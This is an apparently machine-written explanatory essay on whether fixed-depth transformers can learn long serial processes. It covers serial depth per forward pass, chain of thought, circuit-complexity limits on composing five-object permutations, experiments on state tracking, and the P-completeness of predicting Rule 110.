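# Can a fixed-depth transformer learn a process that takes thousands of steps, or only its results?

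## Fixed-depth models and what learning a process could mean

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, takes in text and predicts what comes next. In the standard design, it performs the same limited number of consecutive operations for every prediction, however hard the prediction is. The processes that produce its training text have no such limit. A program may run for millions of steps before it prints one number, and a mathematician may discard a month of attempts before writing one line. Researchers disagree about whether a transformer can learn such a process from the resulting text, or only what the process tends to output. Part of the disagreement is about how much computation fits into one prediction, and part arises because "learning the process" can mean at least four things.

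### Inside one prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer usually has two sublayers. In the attention sublayer, each position takes in information from the positions before it. The other sublayer is a small network that transforms each position's vector separately. The weights, billions of numbers learned in training, determine what every sublayer does. After the last layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Sampling means drawing one token according to those probabilities.

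A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. A model needs one forward pass for each token it writes. After each pass, it adds the sampled token to the end of the input and begins the next pass with the same weights.

A serial step is an operation that cannot start until an earlier one has finished. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of such steps. A thousand separate additions have a serial depth of one, since a thousand adders could do them at once, while doubling a number a thousand times, one after another, has a serial depth of a thousand. Transformers do a lot of parallel work in each pass but relatively little serial work. A fixed-depth transformer has the same number of layers, and so the same serial depth per pass, for every input.

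How large that depth is depends on what counts as a step. If each sublayer counts as one, a model with 100 layers takes about 200 steps. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, comes close to this: *Biological computing underhang*, a forum post comparing artificial networks with the cortex, gives it 192. But a sublayer contains long sums, and adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. At Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, broke the work down into operations on at most two numbers. They arrived at an upper bound of 11,662 steps for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models. For standard transformers in general, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

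depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors and S the number of tokens in the input; the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and an input of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 100 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 8,200. So "200 steps" and "8,200 steps" can describe the same model. Under either count the design sets the number, and the difficulty of the text has no influence on it.

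Sheffield and colleagues found that this number has grown only slowly among open models in recent years and does not exceed 17,000 in any that reason in text. They also report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the company's frontier models, including its new model Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Longer inputs and sampled tokens

A longer input does not let a fixed-depth model carry out a longer chain of computation. In *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, Wyeth (2025) wrote that a model can spend only a fixed number of compute cycles on each prediction. A commenter, hmys, pointed out that later positions can use the vectors from earlier ones, so a model can prepare at one token for a prediction a hundred tokens later. Wyeth conceded that models could therefore consider a text in greater and greater depth as it grew. Another commenter, williawa, then wrote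 out the operations of a two-layer model in order and showed that Wyeth had conceded too much, and Wyeth changed his mind again.

When a two-layer model reads the text A B C, layer 1 builds its vector for C from the input vectors for A, B and C. Layer 2 then builds its vector for C from layer 1's vectors for all three tokens. It cannot use layer 2's vectors for A and B, because attention takes its input from the layer below. Information therefore moves up a layer whenever it moves to a later token, and after two moves it is at the top. With a million tokens instead of three, the model would compute far more vectors in parallel, but no chain of computation could have more steps than the model has layers. Wyeth accepted that a model keeps most of its earlier work but gets no additional steps in which to build on it.

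The number of steps grows slightly with the length of the input, because attention sums over all the tokens and a longer sum takes more rounds of pairwise addition. For Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the total at 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps for T tokens. Going from a single token to the longest input the model accepts adds 340 steps, or about 3 percent.

Sampling is different because each sampled token becomes input to the next pass. The top layer's result affects which token is sampled, and that token can then go through every layer again. The chain therefore grows with the number of tokens. A model with 100 layers of two sublayers each takes 200 steps per token, so it can build a chain of a million steps over 5,000 sampled tokens. This is why chain of thought, intermediate text that a model writes and then reads before it answers, adds depth.

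Each link in that chain is narrow, however. A token from a vocabulary of 151,936 carries at most log₂ 151,936, or about 17 bits, while the vector from which the model chose it, with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, has room for 65,536 bits. All 5,000 tokens together carry at most about 86,000 bits, roughly 11 kilobytes, for a computation a million steps long. Later passes can still use the other vectors through attention, but *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes these vectors as "depth-frozen", meaning that a vector from layer 60 is available only to layers above 60, and only the token returns to layer 1. The paper's own design also feeds back the top vector, which makes the link much wider without increasing the order of serial depth per generated token.

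*The case against continuous chain of thought neuralese* argues for the narrow link because rounding each result to a token removes small errors and makes large ones visible, so a model can correct them. A vector fed back directly isn't rounded this way. In a long calculation with exact intermediate results, a token's 17 clean bits may therefore be more useful than a vector's 65,536 slightly wrong ones, though the vector may be better for a half-formed idea that nobody has words for.

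### The argument that the steps cannot be inside

These numbers support a short argument against a fixed-depth transformer learning a long process. The generator is the process that produced the data, such as a program, a learning agent or a person.

1. The generator takes many serial steps, often far more for some parts of its output than for others.
2. A forward pass takes few serial steps, and the same number for every token.
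3. Training adjusts the weights, and the weights determine only what one pass computes.
4. So the generator's steps cannot be inside the pass, and the model can have learned only the outcomes.

People were making this argument on AI forums by 2022, with GPT-3 as the example. One run of GPT-3 takes constant time, so it cannot contain an algorithm whose running time grows with the input, such as long division. GPT-3 could memorise the answers for small numbers, and its layers could carry out a limited number of division steps in sequence, but no amount of retraining would let it divide numbers of every length in a single pass. Wyeth relied on the same limit in 2025, adding that training on next-token prediction does little to encourage deliberation across many tokens.

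The two versions led to opposite forecasts. In 2022 the limit was a reason to expect human-level AI by about 2030, because if a constant-time predictor could already write stories and working code, then much of what people call intelligence must need less computation than they had thought. Wyeth expected human-level AI to take decades. *Process vs. Product*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, attributed the success of language models partly to the shallowness of the tasks, an explanation that could support either forecast. The two versions share the same bound on depth but differ on how much of what matters requires deep computation.

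Some of the premises are less secure than others. The generator may have taken many steps that its output did not need. There may be a shortcut, a shallower computation that gives the same result without going through the steps, although circuit-complexity theory limits which shortcuts can exist. Composing permutations and running cellular automata test whether the steps are needed in processes simple enough to analyse, while hashes, factorisations and proofs test this on text for which the work is hard to skip.

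The firmest premise is that a pass takes few steps, but it applies only to a single pass through a fixed stack of layers. A model that writes out its reasoning can take more steps by using many passes, and a looped model can take more within one pass by applying the same layers repeatedly.

During pretraining on text, the error signal travels back through attention to earlier positions, as hmys noted, but it can't travel back through a sampled token, because picking one token from a list is not differentiable. Reinforcement learning rewards whole sampled answers, so it can favour weights whose passes work well in sequence, although the weights still define only a single pass. Two cases test what such a model can learn: a model with frozen weights that imitates an agent whose own weights keep changing, and a model that meets a new field of mathematics only as a textbook in its input.

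The remaining question is whether it follows that a model has learned only the outcomes of a process if the steps don't happen inside its forward pass. Planetary orbits are one test case, because a model can predict them well with or without learning the law behind them. Imitating a human expert is another, though critics reply that every inference has a limited compute budget and that good enough imitation may suffice.

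The game-playing program AlphaZero illustrates how a network can learn more than the results of a process without learning the whole process. AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations before each move, and its network learns to predict in one pass what the search will recommend. In *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, a dialogue between habryka and dxu, dxu expects such a network to do something internally that amounts to looking beyond the next move. To habryka, this means that the network has a heuristic model of the search that fits into a single pass. dxu adds that the network's predictions will at some point stop improving with more training, even though attaching a real search would still improve them.

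### Four things "learning the process" could mean

A very small generator helps separate the meanings of "learning a process". It takes a starting number from 1 to 12 and a count, doubles the number that many times modulo 13 (subtracting 13 whenever the result goes above 12), and prints only the final number. Given 3 and a count of 5, it computes 6, 12, 11, 9 and 5, and prints 5. Suppose the training text covers the starting numbers 1 to 6 and counts up to 20.

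In the weakest sense, learning a process means learning its outcomes, or matching its outputs on inputs like those in training. There are only 120 combinations of starting number and count, so a table with 120 entries is enough. Sheffield and colleagues make a similar distinction when they measure depth. They don't count a shallower model as computing the same function as a deeper one if it only matches the deeper model's benchmark scores.

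A more demanding test is whether the model still gives the right answer when the process runs longer, say from 3 with a count of 1,000, or starts from another number, such as 7. The table fails both. But a model can pass without doing a thousand doublings. Twelve doublings multiply a number by 4,096, which is 1 more than a multiple of 13, so they bring every number back to itself. Since 1,000 is 83 × 12 + 4, four doublings give the same answer as a thousand, which is 9 when starting from 3. A model that divides the count by 12 and keeps the remainder is right at every length, but it never computes most of the states that the generator goes through.

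Someone who cares about how a model reaches its answer will want it to go through the same intermediate states as the process. For the run from 3 to 5, a researcher could examine the vectors at successive layers and look for 6, 12, 11 and 9 in that order. A single pass has enough layers for this only if the run is short. Even then, finding these states could be misleading, because each layer might have learned its own table for doubling. Such a model would go through the right states until it ran out of layers, but it would have no single doubling operation that it could reuse for another step.

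The remaining meaning is that the model's weights hold a step rule it can apply repeatedly, such as one that takes any number from 1 to 12 and returns its double modulo 13. Each pass then needs to do only one doubling. The text records each answer, which becomes the next input, so a run can be any length, at one token per doubling. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a much more general construction of this type, a transformer that simulates a Turing machine (the standard theoretical model of a computer). It uses tokens to record the machine's state, the symbols on its tapes and the movements of its heads.

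Of these four, the numbered argument rules out only going through a thousand intermediate states, one after another, inside a pass of 200 steps. The table, the remainder trick and the single doubling all fit easily within one pass. Concluding that a model cannot have the step rule requires a further reason, for instance that the rule is itself too deep for one pass, or that training could not find it from the training text.

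### What a model can represent, what training finds, what sampling produces

A transformer can represent a process if some setting of its weights would carry the process out. In theory, this requirement is easy to meet. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that a model of constant size can carry out any computation, given enough tokens and a long enough context. Even a single pass can imitate any process if the model is big enough to store a table of the answers. The full table for doubling modulo 13 is tiny, but the table for a hundred-digit prime would not fit in the universe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count only circuits of reasonable size when they define depth. They add that being able to store all of a system's answers would not show that the system does no serial reasoning.

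Training may not find such weights, even if they exist. The 120-entry table, the remainder trick and repeated use of the step rule all give the same answers on the training text, so their training error is the same. Which one the network learns depends on which is easiest to reach by small adjustments to the weights. In the comments on Wyeth's post, Vladimir Nesov argued that long written reasoning can probably represent the computations that general intelligence requires. He presented this as a necessary condition, not as a forecast that training would get there. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes accepts that a network with a large enough internal state could in principle copy the updates of another learning algorithm, but he expects that training would never find the weights in practice. Proofs about what transformers can represent do not refute this claim about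 training, but he offers no proof that training must fail.

A model may learn a rule in training but not use it when generating text. The generator above prints only final numbers, so a model that imitates it faithfully also prints a final number immediately, without using its doubling rule, if it has one. habryka describes a similar case in the dialogue with dxu. A model with a short context could keep a long problem in its context by restating it periodically, but a model trained to imitate people will do that only as often as people do. habryka guesses that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning would teach the habit. Reliability is a separate obstacle. If each doubling is correct 99.9 percent of the time and nothing corrects the mistakes, a run of 1,000 doublings has no errors only about 37 percent of the time.

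## Composing permutations: right answers without the steps

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone makes T swaps, each between two cups, and a model that reads the list of swaps must output each cup's final position. Following the swaps in order takes T serial steps, too many for one forward pass when T is large, but a shortcut may need far fewer. Circuit-complexity theory gives a fairly precise account of how few steps are enough, and researchers have trained many transformers on the task to see which solutions the models learn.

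### The cups as a finite automaton

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that reads symbols one at a time. A fixed table gives the next state for every combination of current state and symbol:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t),

where q_t is the state after t symbols, σ_t is the t-th symbol and δ is the table. For the cups, the states are the 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders of the row. The symbols are the ten pairs of positions that someone could swap, so the table has 1,200 entries. From ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE, and then swapping positions 2 and 3 gives BCADE. At every step the current row is all that anyone needs to remember.

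*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) calls tasks of this kind "state tracking". A text lists updates to a situation, and the reader has to work out the final state. Examples include following the pieces in a chess game and the variables in a program.

A transformer with T layers could use the table directly, making the first swap in layer 1, the second in layer 2 and so on. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked whether far fewer layers would be enough. They counted a solution as a shortcut only if its depth grows more slowly than T, and they excluded networks wide enough to memorise the answer to every possible list.

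### When counting is enough

The simplest case is a coin that is either turned over (1) or left alone (0) at each step. Whether the coin ends up flipped depends only on the parity of the number of ones, meaning whether it is odd or even. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the ones can be counted all at once. An attention sublayer that gives every position equal weight computes the fraction of ones, and the small network after it converts that fraction into odd or even. Liu and colleagues showed that one layer is enough for a sequence of any length.

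With cups, the order of the swaps matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turned ABCDE into BCADE, but the same two swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. Counting how often each swap occurs therefore doesn't determine the final arrangement. It does rule some out, since an odd number of swaps can lead to only 60 of the 120 arrangements.

Some problems in which order matters still have shortcuts of constant depth. With three cups, every rearrangement is a rotation of the row by zero, one or two places, with or without a swap of one fixed pair. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes how a model can then find the final arrangement in two rounds of addition, however long the sequence is. The model first computes, for every step in the sequence at once, whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. It then adds up the rotations, subtracting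 those that follow an odd number of swaps, and takes the remainder after dividing by 3.

Shuffling four cups breaks down into a few more rounds of the same sort. Liu and colleagues generalised this with the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a 1965 result that splits automata into simple components. If the components are only counters and memory cells that a symbol can reset, the automaton is "solvable", and a transformer can simulate it with a number of layers that depends on the automaton's number of states, not on T. Five cups are the shortest row for which this doesn't work.

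### The limit on fixed depth

The obstacle with five cups involves two classes of problems, both defined by circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each input length has its own circuit, and the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length.

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. A gate may take any number of inputs and check whether at least k of them are 1.
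- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, using ordinary AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, because a shallow tree of small gates can compute the same function as one large threshold gate (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*). According to *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025), it is widely conjectured that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰. The conjecture was still unproven in August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, listed as open whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, a class that includes all of NC¹.

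In the 1980s David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is complete for NC¹. The problem is itself in NC¹, and every other problem in NC¹ can be rewritten, with very little computation, as a list of moves for five cups. The construction represents a bit as a series of moves that leaves the row alone if the bit is 0 and cycles all five cups if it is 1. To compute "A and B", it performs A's moves, then B's, then undoes A's and then undoes B's. Everything cancels if either bit is 0, but not if both are 1, because the two cycles give different results in different orders. With five cups, the cycles can be chosen so that what is left over is again a cycle of all five, which can serve as an input to the next gate. With four cups, three rounds of nesting always bring the row back to where it started, so the result no longer depends on the bits.

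Each layer of gates multiplies the number of moves by about four, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a list of moves of polynomial length. A constant-depth circuit for the cups would therefore solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal. Any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps, so the moves can be single swaps. *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contexualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (2025) states the problem in this form.

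The other half of the argument is that fixed-depth transformers are in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers if its numbers are O(log T) bits long, which is enough to count the input or point to any place in it. Liu and colleagues combined this kind of bound with Barrington's result to show that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can track five cups correctly in one pass once T is large enough.

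The assumption about precision makes little practical difference, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to levels of precision far beyond what anyone could compute with. The other assumptions matter more. The theorem applies to a single pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that it doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, which is why written steps can help. The theorem also requires a correct answer for every list of swaps, so being right 99 percent of the time would not be enough, though Merrill and Sabharwal add that such results often extend to approximate answers.

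The most important assumption is that T grows without limit while the depth stays the same. The theorem does not give the length at which a model with 100 layers must start to fail, and it does not rule out a perfect answer for 1,000 swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their results are asymptotic and that transformers may solve such problems easily when the input is short.

### Ten levels for a thousand swaps

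Another way of doing the calculation shows how short is short enough. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves the cup in position 1 to 3, the one in 2 to 1, and the one in 3 to 2. One can work this out without knowing which cups are in the row. So the last two swaps on the list can be combined at the same time as the first two, without first working out the order of the cups in between.

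With 1,000 swaps, the first round combines neighbours and leaves 500 rearrangements. Nine more rounds leave 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The ten rounds use 999 compositions, about as many operations as the step-by-step method, but the longest chain of compositions is 10 instead of about 1,000. Doubling the number of swaps adds one round.

This works because the combined effect of any number of swaps is always one of 120 rearrangements. Cellular automata lack such a compact summary in general, and for some of them nobody knows a parallel solution.

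When a model has to report the row after every swap, as in most of the experiments, each position combines its own block of swaps with the block just before it, and the blocks double in length with each layer. The row after swap 1,000 then comes from the row after swap 488 and the combined effect of the next 512 swaps. The row after swap 488 comes from the one after swap 232, and so on back through 104, 40, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Only these eight of the 999 intermediate rows contribute to the final answer. The model computes the other rows in parallel, as outputs for their own positions.

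Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate every finite automaton this way, with depth proportional to log T. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n symbols. By this formula, 1,000 swaps need at most 45 layers, and 100 layers are enough for more than eight million. A model of ordinary depth is therefore deep enough to compute the correct answer for every list whose length is far below the point at which the theorem applies.

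Their experiments came surprisingly close to the theory. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of even permutations of five objects, which are as hard to compose as the full set. They then recorded the longest stretch over which each depth stayed at least 95 percent accurate. The best models followed

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

where d is the number of layers. At 24 layers this gives about 310 moves. Extended beyond the depths they tested, it gives 32 layers for 1,000. Width was a poor substitute for depth, since a six-layer model gained only about seven moves each time they doubled its width.

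*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) identifies a practical drawback of working this way. As the state moves into deeper layers, the model has more difficulty using it. If the model needs a cup's position for further reasoning, that position may be available only near the top of the stack.

### What training finds

In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested whether training produces such shortcuts, using 19 automata, including counters, nested brackets, movement along a line with walls, and permutations of four and five objects. They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers to give the state after each symbol in random sequences of 100 symbols. On every automaton, the best models got more than 99 percent of the states right on new sequences of the same length.

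For all permutations of five objects, the best of 20 runs reached 51.8 percent accuracy with 8 layers and 99.3 percent with 13. These figures are averages over all 100 positions, including the easy early ones. Training was unstable, and the median run with 13 layers reached only 91.2 percent.

These models had learned the outcomes without memorising them, since each saw at most about a million of the 8¹⁰⁰ possible sequences (eight possible moves at each of 100 places). Nor had they gone through the states one after another, because 13 layers are too few for 100 successive transitions. The experiment is less informative about the boundary between four objects and five. Permutations of four objects have a shortcut of constant depth, but the models needed 13 layers to pass 99 percent on them, compared with 7 for the even permutations of five. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger set may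 give the model more informative labels. In any case, the theoretical difference between constant and logarithmic depth does not show at length 100.

The failures appeared when the researchers changed the balance of ones and zeros in the test data. The parity training sequences contained about as many ones as zeros, and accuracy fell as the test sequences moved away from that balance. Plots of accuracy against the number of ones suggested that the models were counting the ones and then looking up whether the total was odd or even, so they struggled with totals they had rarely seen. In a sequence of 100 random bits, the number of ones falls between 35 and 65 about 99.8 percent of the time, so a model gets almost no practice with a total of 80. A machine that switches between "odd" and "even" each time it reads a one doesn't have this problem, because it never uses the total.

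Accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences, partly because the models had never seen the later position numbers. Randomly shifting the numbers during training reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed perfectly accurate. Recurrent networks read one symbol at a time and update a fixed-size state with the same weights at every step, so their structure resembles the automaton's. Liu and colleagues got the same reliability from a transformer only by training it to write out the intermediate states.

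### The algorithm inside the trained models

In 2025, Li and colleagues investigated which shortcut transformers use, a question Liu and colleagues had not tried to answer for their own models. They worked mostly with Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 12 layers. They trained it further on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects, then compared its internal vectors with those that several possible algorithms would produce.

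The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the current state from the vectors at each layer. The state would become readable at one more position per layer if the model worked step by step, but at twice as many positions per layer if it built a tree. The number of readable positions nearly doubled from layer to layer. In a separate test, the researchers ran the model on a list with a changed first move and replaced some of the internal vectors with those from the original list. The positions that still affected the final answer became fewer from layer to layer, in the pattern expected of a tree.

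Some models used the tree alone. Others first worked out whether the total permutation was odd or even, which eliminates half the answers, and then used something like a tree for the rest. GPT-2-type models split roughly evenly between the two methods, and changing only the order of the training data sometimes changed which one a model learned. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any of the models. They also did not find the constant-depth method for three objects, although it would have been shallower. They caution that their tests can rule out an algorithm but cannot prove that a model uses exactly the one that fits.

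So these models do not go through the process's states in order. They do seem to have learned that rearrangements can be combined in groups, which is much more than memorising a list of answers. But both kinds of model were accurate only up to roughly the length of their training sequences, and then failed abruptly. The pure tree stayed accurate on somewhat longer lists, but what it had learned about combining rearrangements did not carry over to much longer ones.

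### Each length learned almost separately

A model with a reusable step rule should need little extra data for each new length, because practice on five steps is also practice for six. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, turned this into a measurement. For each length n from 2 to L, they found the smallest number of training sequences, N_n, with which a model could learn that length alone. They also found the number N_joint that a single model needed to learn all the lengths together. The sharing factor is

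κ = (N_2 + N_3 + … + N_L) / N_joint.

Suppose a model needs 100 sequences to learn each of nine lengths separately. If one model can learn all nine from 100 sequences in total, κ is 9, and what it learned at one length also worked for the others. If it needs 900, κ is 1, and learning the nine lengths together took as much data as learning nine unrelated tasks.

Across more than 200,000 training runs, mainly on adding numbers and keeping the remainder, transformers had sharing factors of about 1 or less. The lowest was 0.28, for transformers that wrote out their partial sums. They needed more than three times as much data to learn the lengths together as to learn them separately. Recurrent networks had factors well above 1, except when they had to read the whole input before writing out the partial sums. The pattern was the same for permutations of five objects.

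The transformer needed far more data than the LSTM. To learn addition modulo 5 on sequences of mixed lengths up to 20, with the correct running total given after every number, the transformer needed about 2 million sequences and the LSTM needed 80. With only the final answer to learn from, the transformer needed 549 sequences to learn parity up to length 10, compared with 21 for the LSTM, and it never learned parity up to length 20. The final-answer case matters because ordinary text often gives the result of a process without its intermediate states. Liu and colleagues found something similar in 2022. When they hid most of the states during training, the transformers stopped finding good solutions, but the LSTM still found them.

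This is fairly strong evidence that these transformers had no reusable rule for carrying out a step. But the models were small, with six layers in the main experiments, and were trained from scratch on artificial tasks. A large language model pretrained on text might reuse more of what it learns at one length for other lengths, but the study doesn't test that.

Lack of depth cannot explain all of these failures. At twice the training length, the transformers were close to chance even on parity, which a single layer can solve at any length. Tracking five cups over 200 swaps instead of 100 takes only one more level of the tree. The theorem's limit applies to sufficiently long inputs, but these models failed at much shorter lengths than depth alone would explain, because they had learned solutions specific to their training lengths.

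*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) later reported similar results. A transformer learned to count modulo 2 and modulo 6, but only up to the training length. On permutations of three objects, which have a constant-depth solution, it fitted the training sequences but did not generalise to others. Two recurrent models passed all three tasks at length 1,000. Li and colleagues had succeeded on three objects with a million sequences, so the amount of data probably explains part of the difference.

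*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) compares how well models track the order of five objects as pairs are swapped. On sequences eight times the training length, a standard transformer found the right final order less than 1 percent of the time, about as often as guessing among the 120 possible orders would. A model that passed its last internal state from each token to the next reached 97 percent. Passing that state on only once every four tokens cut accuracy at length 64 from 100 to 20 percent.

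But recurrence does not guarantee a rule that works at every length. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that recurrence helped only with suitable representations of the moves and their positions. Making a fixed-depth transformer larger did not help as much, but even the recurrent models' accuracy fell almost to chance on much longer sequences.

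## Cellular automata: predicting many steps ahead in one pass

A sequence of cup swaps has a parallel shortcut because any number of swaps combines into a single rearrangement. A cellular automaton is just as simple to run one step at a time, but its steps usually don't combine into anything as compact. For some automata, complexity theory gives good reasons to think that no method can compute a distant row quickly, no matter how much of the work it does in parallel. Transformers trained to predict distant rows in one pass sometimes learn nothing and sometimes learn far more than the rule that produced the rows.

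### Running Rule 110 by hand

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step all the cells update at once, and a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations, so a rule is a table with eight entries, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. This is the table for Rule 110:

| Left, own, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
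|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule gets its number from the bottom line, since 01101110 is 110 in binary. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, puts the same table into words: a 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1s. All other cells keep their values. Starting from a single 1 at the right end of eight cells, with 0s beyond both ends, seven steps give:

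```
start   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
step 1  0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1
step 2  0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1
step 3  0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1
step 4  0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1
step 5  0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1
step 6  0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1
step 7  1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1
```

In step 3, for example, the middle of the three 1s has a 1 on each side and becomes 0, while the 0 just left of the group becomes 1.

Suppose we want to jump several rows at once, as a model does when it combines swaps. A cell depends on three cells in the row before, five cells two rows before, and 2t + 1 cells t rows before, so a table for jumping t rows needs 2^(2t+1) entries. That is 32 entries for two rows, about 2 million for ten, and about 1.6 × 10²⁹ for 48, which is more than any computer could store.

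For some rules, the result of many steps can be described much more briefly than the steps themselves. Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps shift the whole row 48 places to the right and leave its values unchanged. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ. After 64 steps on an endless row, a cell is 1 exactly when the cells 64 places to its left and right had different starting values. A model can compute either result without computing any of the rows in between.

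### What complexity theory proves about shortcuts

Nobody knows a comparable formula for Rule 110, and the main reason to doubt that one exists is that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input. NC is the class that a parallel computer with polynomially many processors can solve much faster, in a number of rounds that grows like a power of the logarithm of that size. A P-complete problem has the same role in P as the five cups have in NC¹, so a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P.

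The standard P-complete problem is to find the output of a logic circuit, given the circuit and its inputs. Each gate is easy to evaluate once its inputs are known, but no one knows a general way to skip ahead to the circuit's output.

Researchers proved in two stages that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. According to *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), Cook and Stephen Wolfram proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation. Cook's starting row has a repeating pattern on the left, another on the right, and a Turing machine's tape encoded between them. This didn't prove that prediction is P-complete, because researchers first assumed that the simulation needed exponentially many rows. If 1,000 steps of a Turing machine took 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, a fast way to predict row one million wouldn't help predict the result of those steps. Turlough Neary and Damien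 Woods then found a simulation that needs only polynomially many rows. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) explains that, as a result, nobody can predict Rule 110 in polylogarithmic time with polynomial hardware unless P = NC.

Predicting Rule 110 has been proved P-complete, but this rules out a fast parallel method only if P is larger than NC, which most complexity theorists believe but no one has proved. A weaker assumption, also unproven, is enough to show that a fixed-depth transformer can't predict Rule 110 in every case. It is that P is larger than TC⁰, the class that contains everything such a model can do in one pass. If P is also larger than NC, Rule 110 is harder for transformers than the cups are, because even a model whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length could not predict it in every case.

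The theorem also covers only the worst case. Under Rule 110, a row of 0s stays all 0s forever, so row one million is easy to predict. The proof of difficulty relies on starting rows built to encode a computer. Random rows don't look like that, so P-completeness does not show that they are hard to predict.

It also doesn't show that a program must compute every row. A program with the 2-million-entry table can move ten rows at a time without computing the nine in between. Even a method that reached row one million in 1,000 rounds would be compatible with the conjecture if the number of rounds grew as the square root of the number of rows, because a square root eventually exceeds every power of the logarithm.

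Wolfram made a stronger claim in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), that for many systems, including very simple ones, no procedure finds the outcome with much less work than running the system itself. He called this computational irreducibility. It concerns a system's ordinary behaviour, rather than the hardest cases that P-completeness describes, and it limits the total amount of work, which P-completeness leaves open. Computing a distant row of an irreducible system requires going through something like the rows before it. But Wolfram proposed irreducibility as a general principle, and the proof of P-completeness doesn't establish it for Rule 110.

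### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to machine learning. It calls a problem "parallel" if threshold circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth can solve it, and "inherently serial" otherwise. These circuits define the class TC, which is the same class as NC. Tracking five cups is parallel under this definition because the required circuit depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps, though the paper describes such problems as serial in a weaker, logarithmic sense.

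The hypothesis is that progress in reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems will require more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. The paper classes four problems as inherently serial: cellular automata, the mechanics of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical question answering. The support for these is uneven. Particular cellular automaton rules have been proved P-complete, whereas the argument for school mathematics is that working through a word problem resembles evaluating a circuit, with each quantity depending on earlier ones. The paper also concludes a little too quickly that each row of Rule 110 must be simulated in sequence because the rule is universal. That step needs Neary and Woods's efficient simulation and the unproven conjecture, and even these rule out only very large speedups.

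The paper then classifies common types of model:

| Type of model | Can its steps run in parallel? | Can it solve inherently serial problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network, one pass | Yes | No |
| Transformer, one pass | Yes | No |
| State-space model, one pass | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network | No | Yes |
| Repeated layers | No | Yes |
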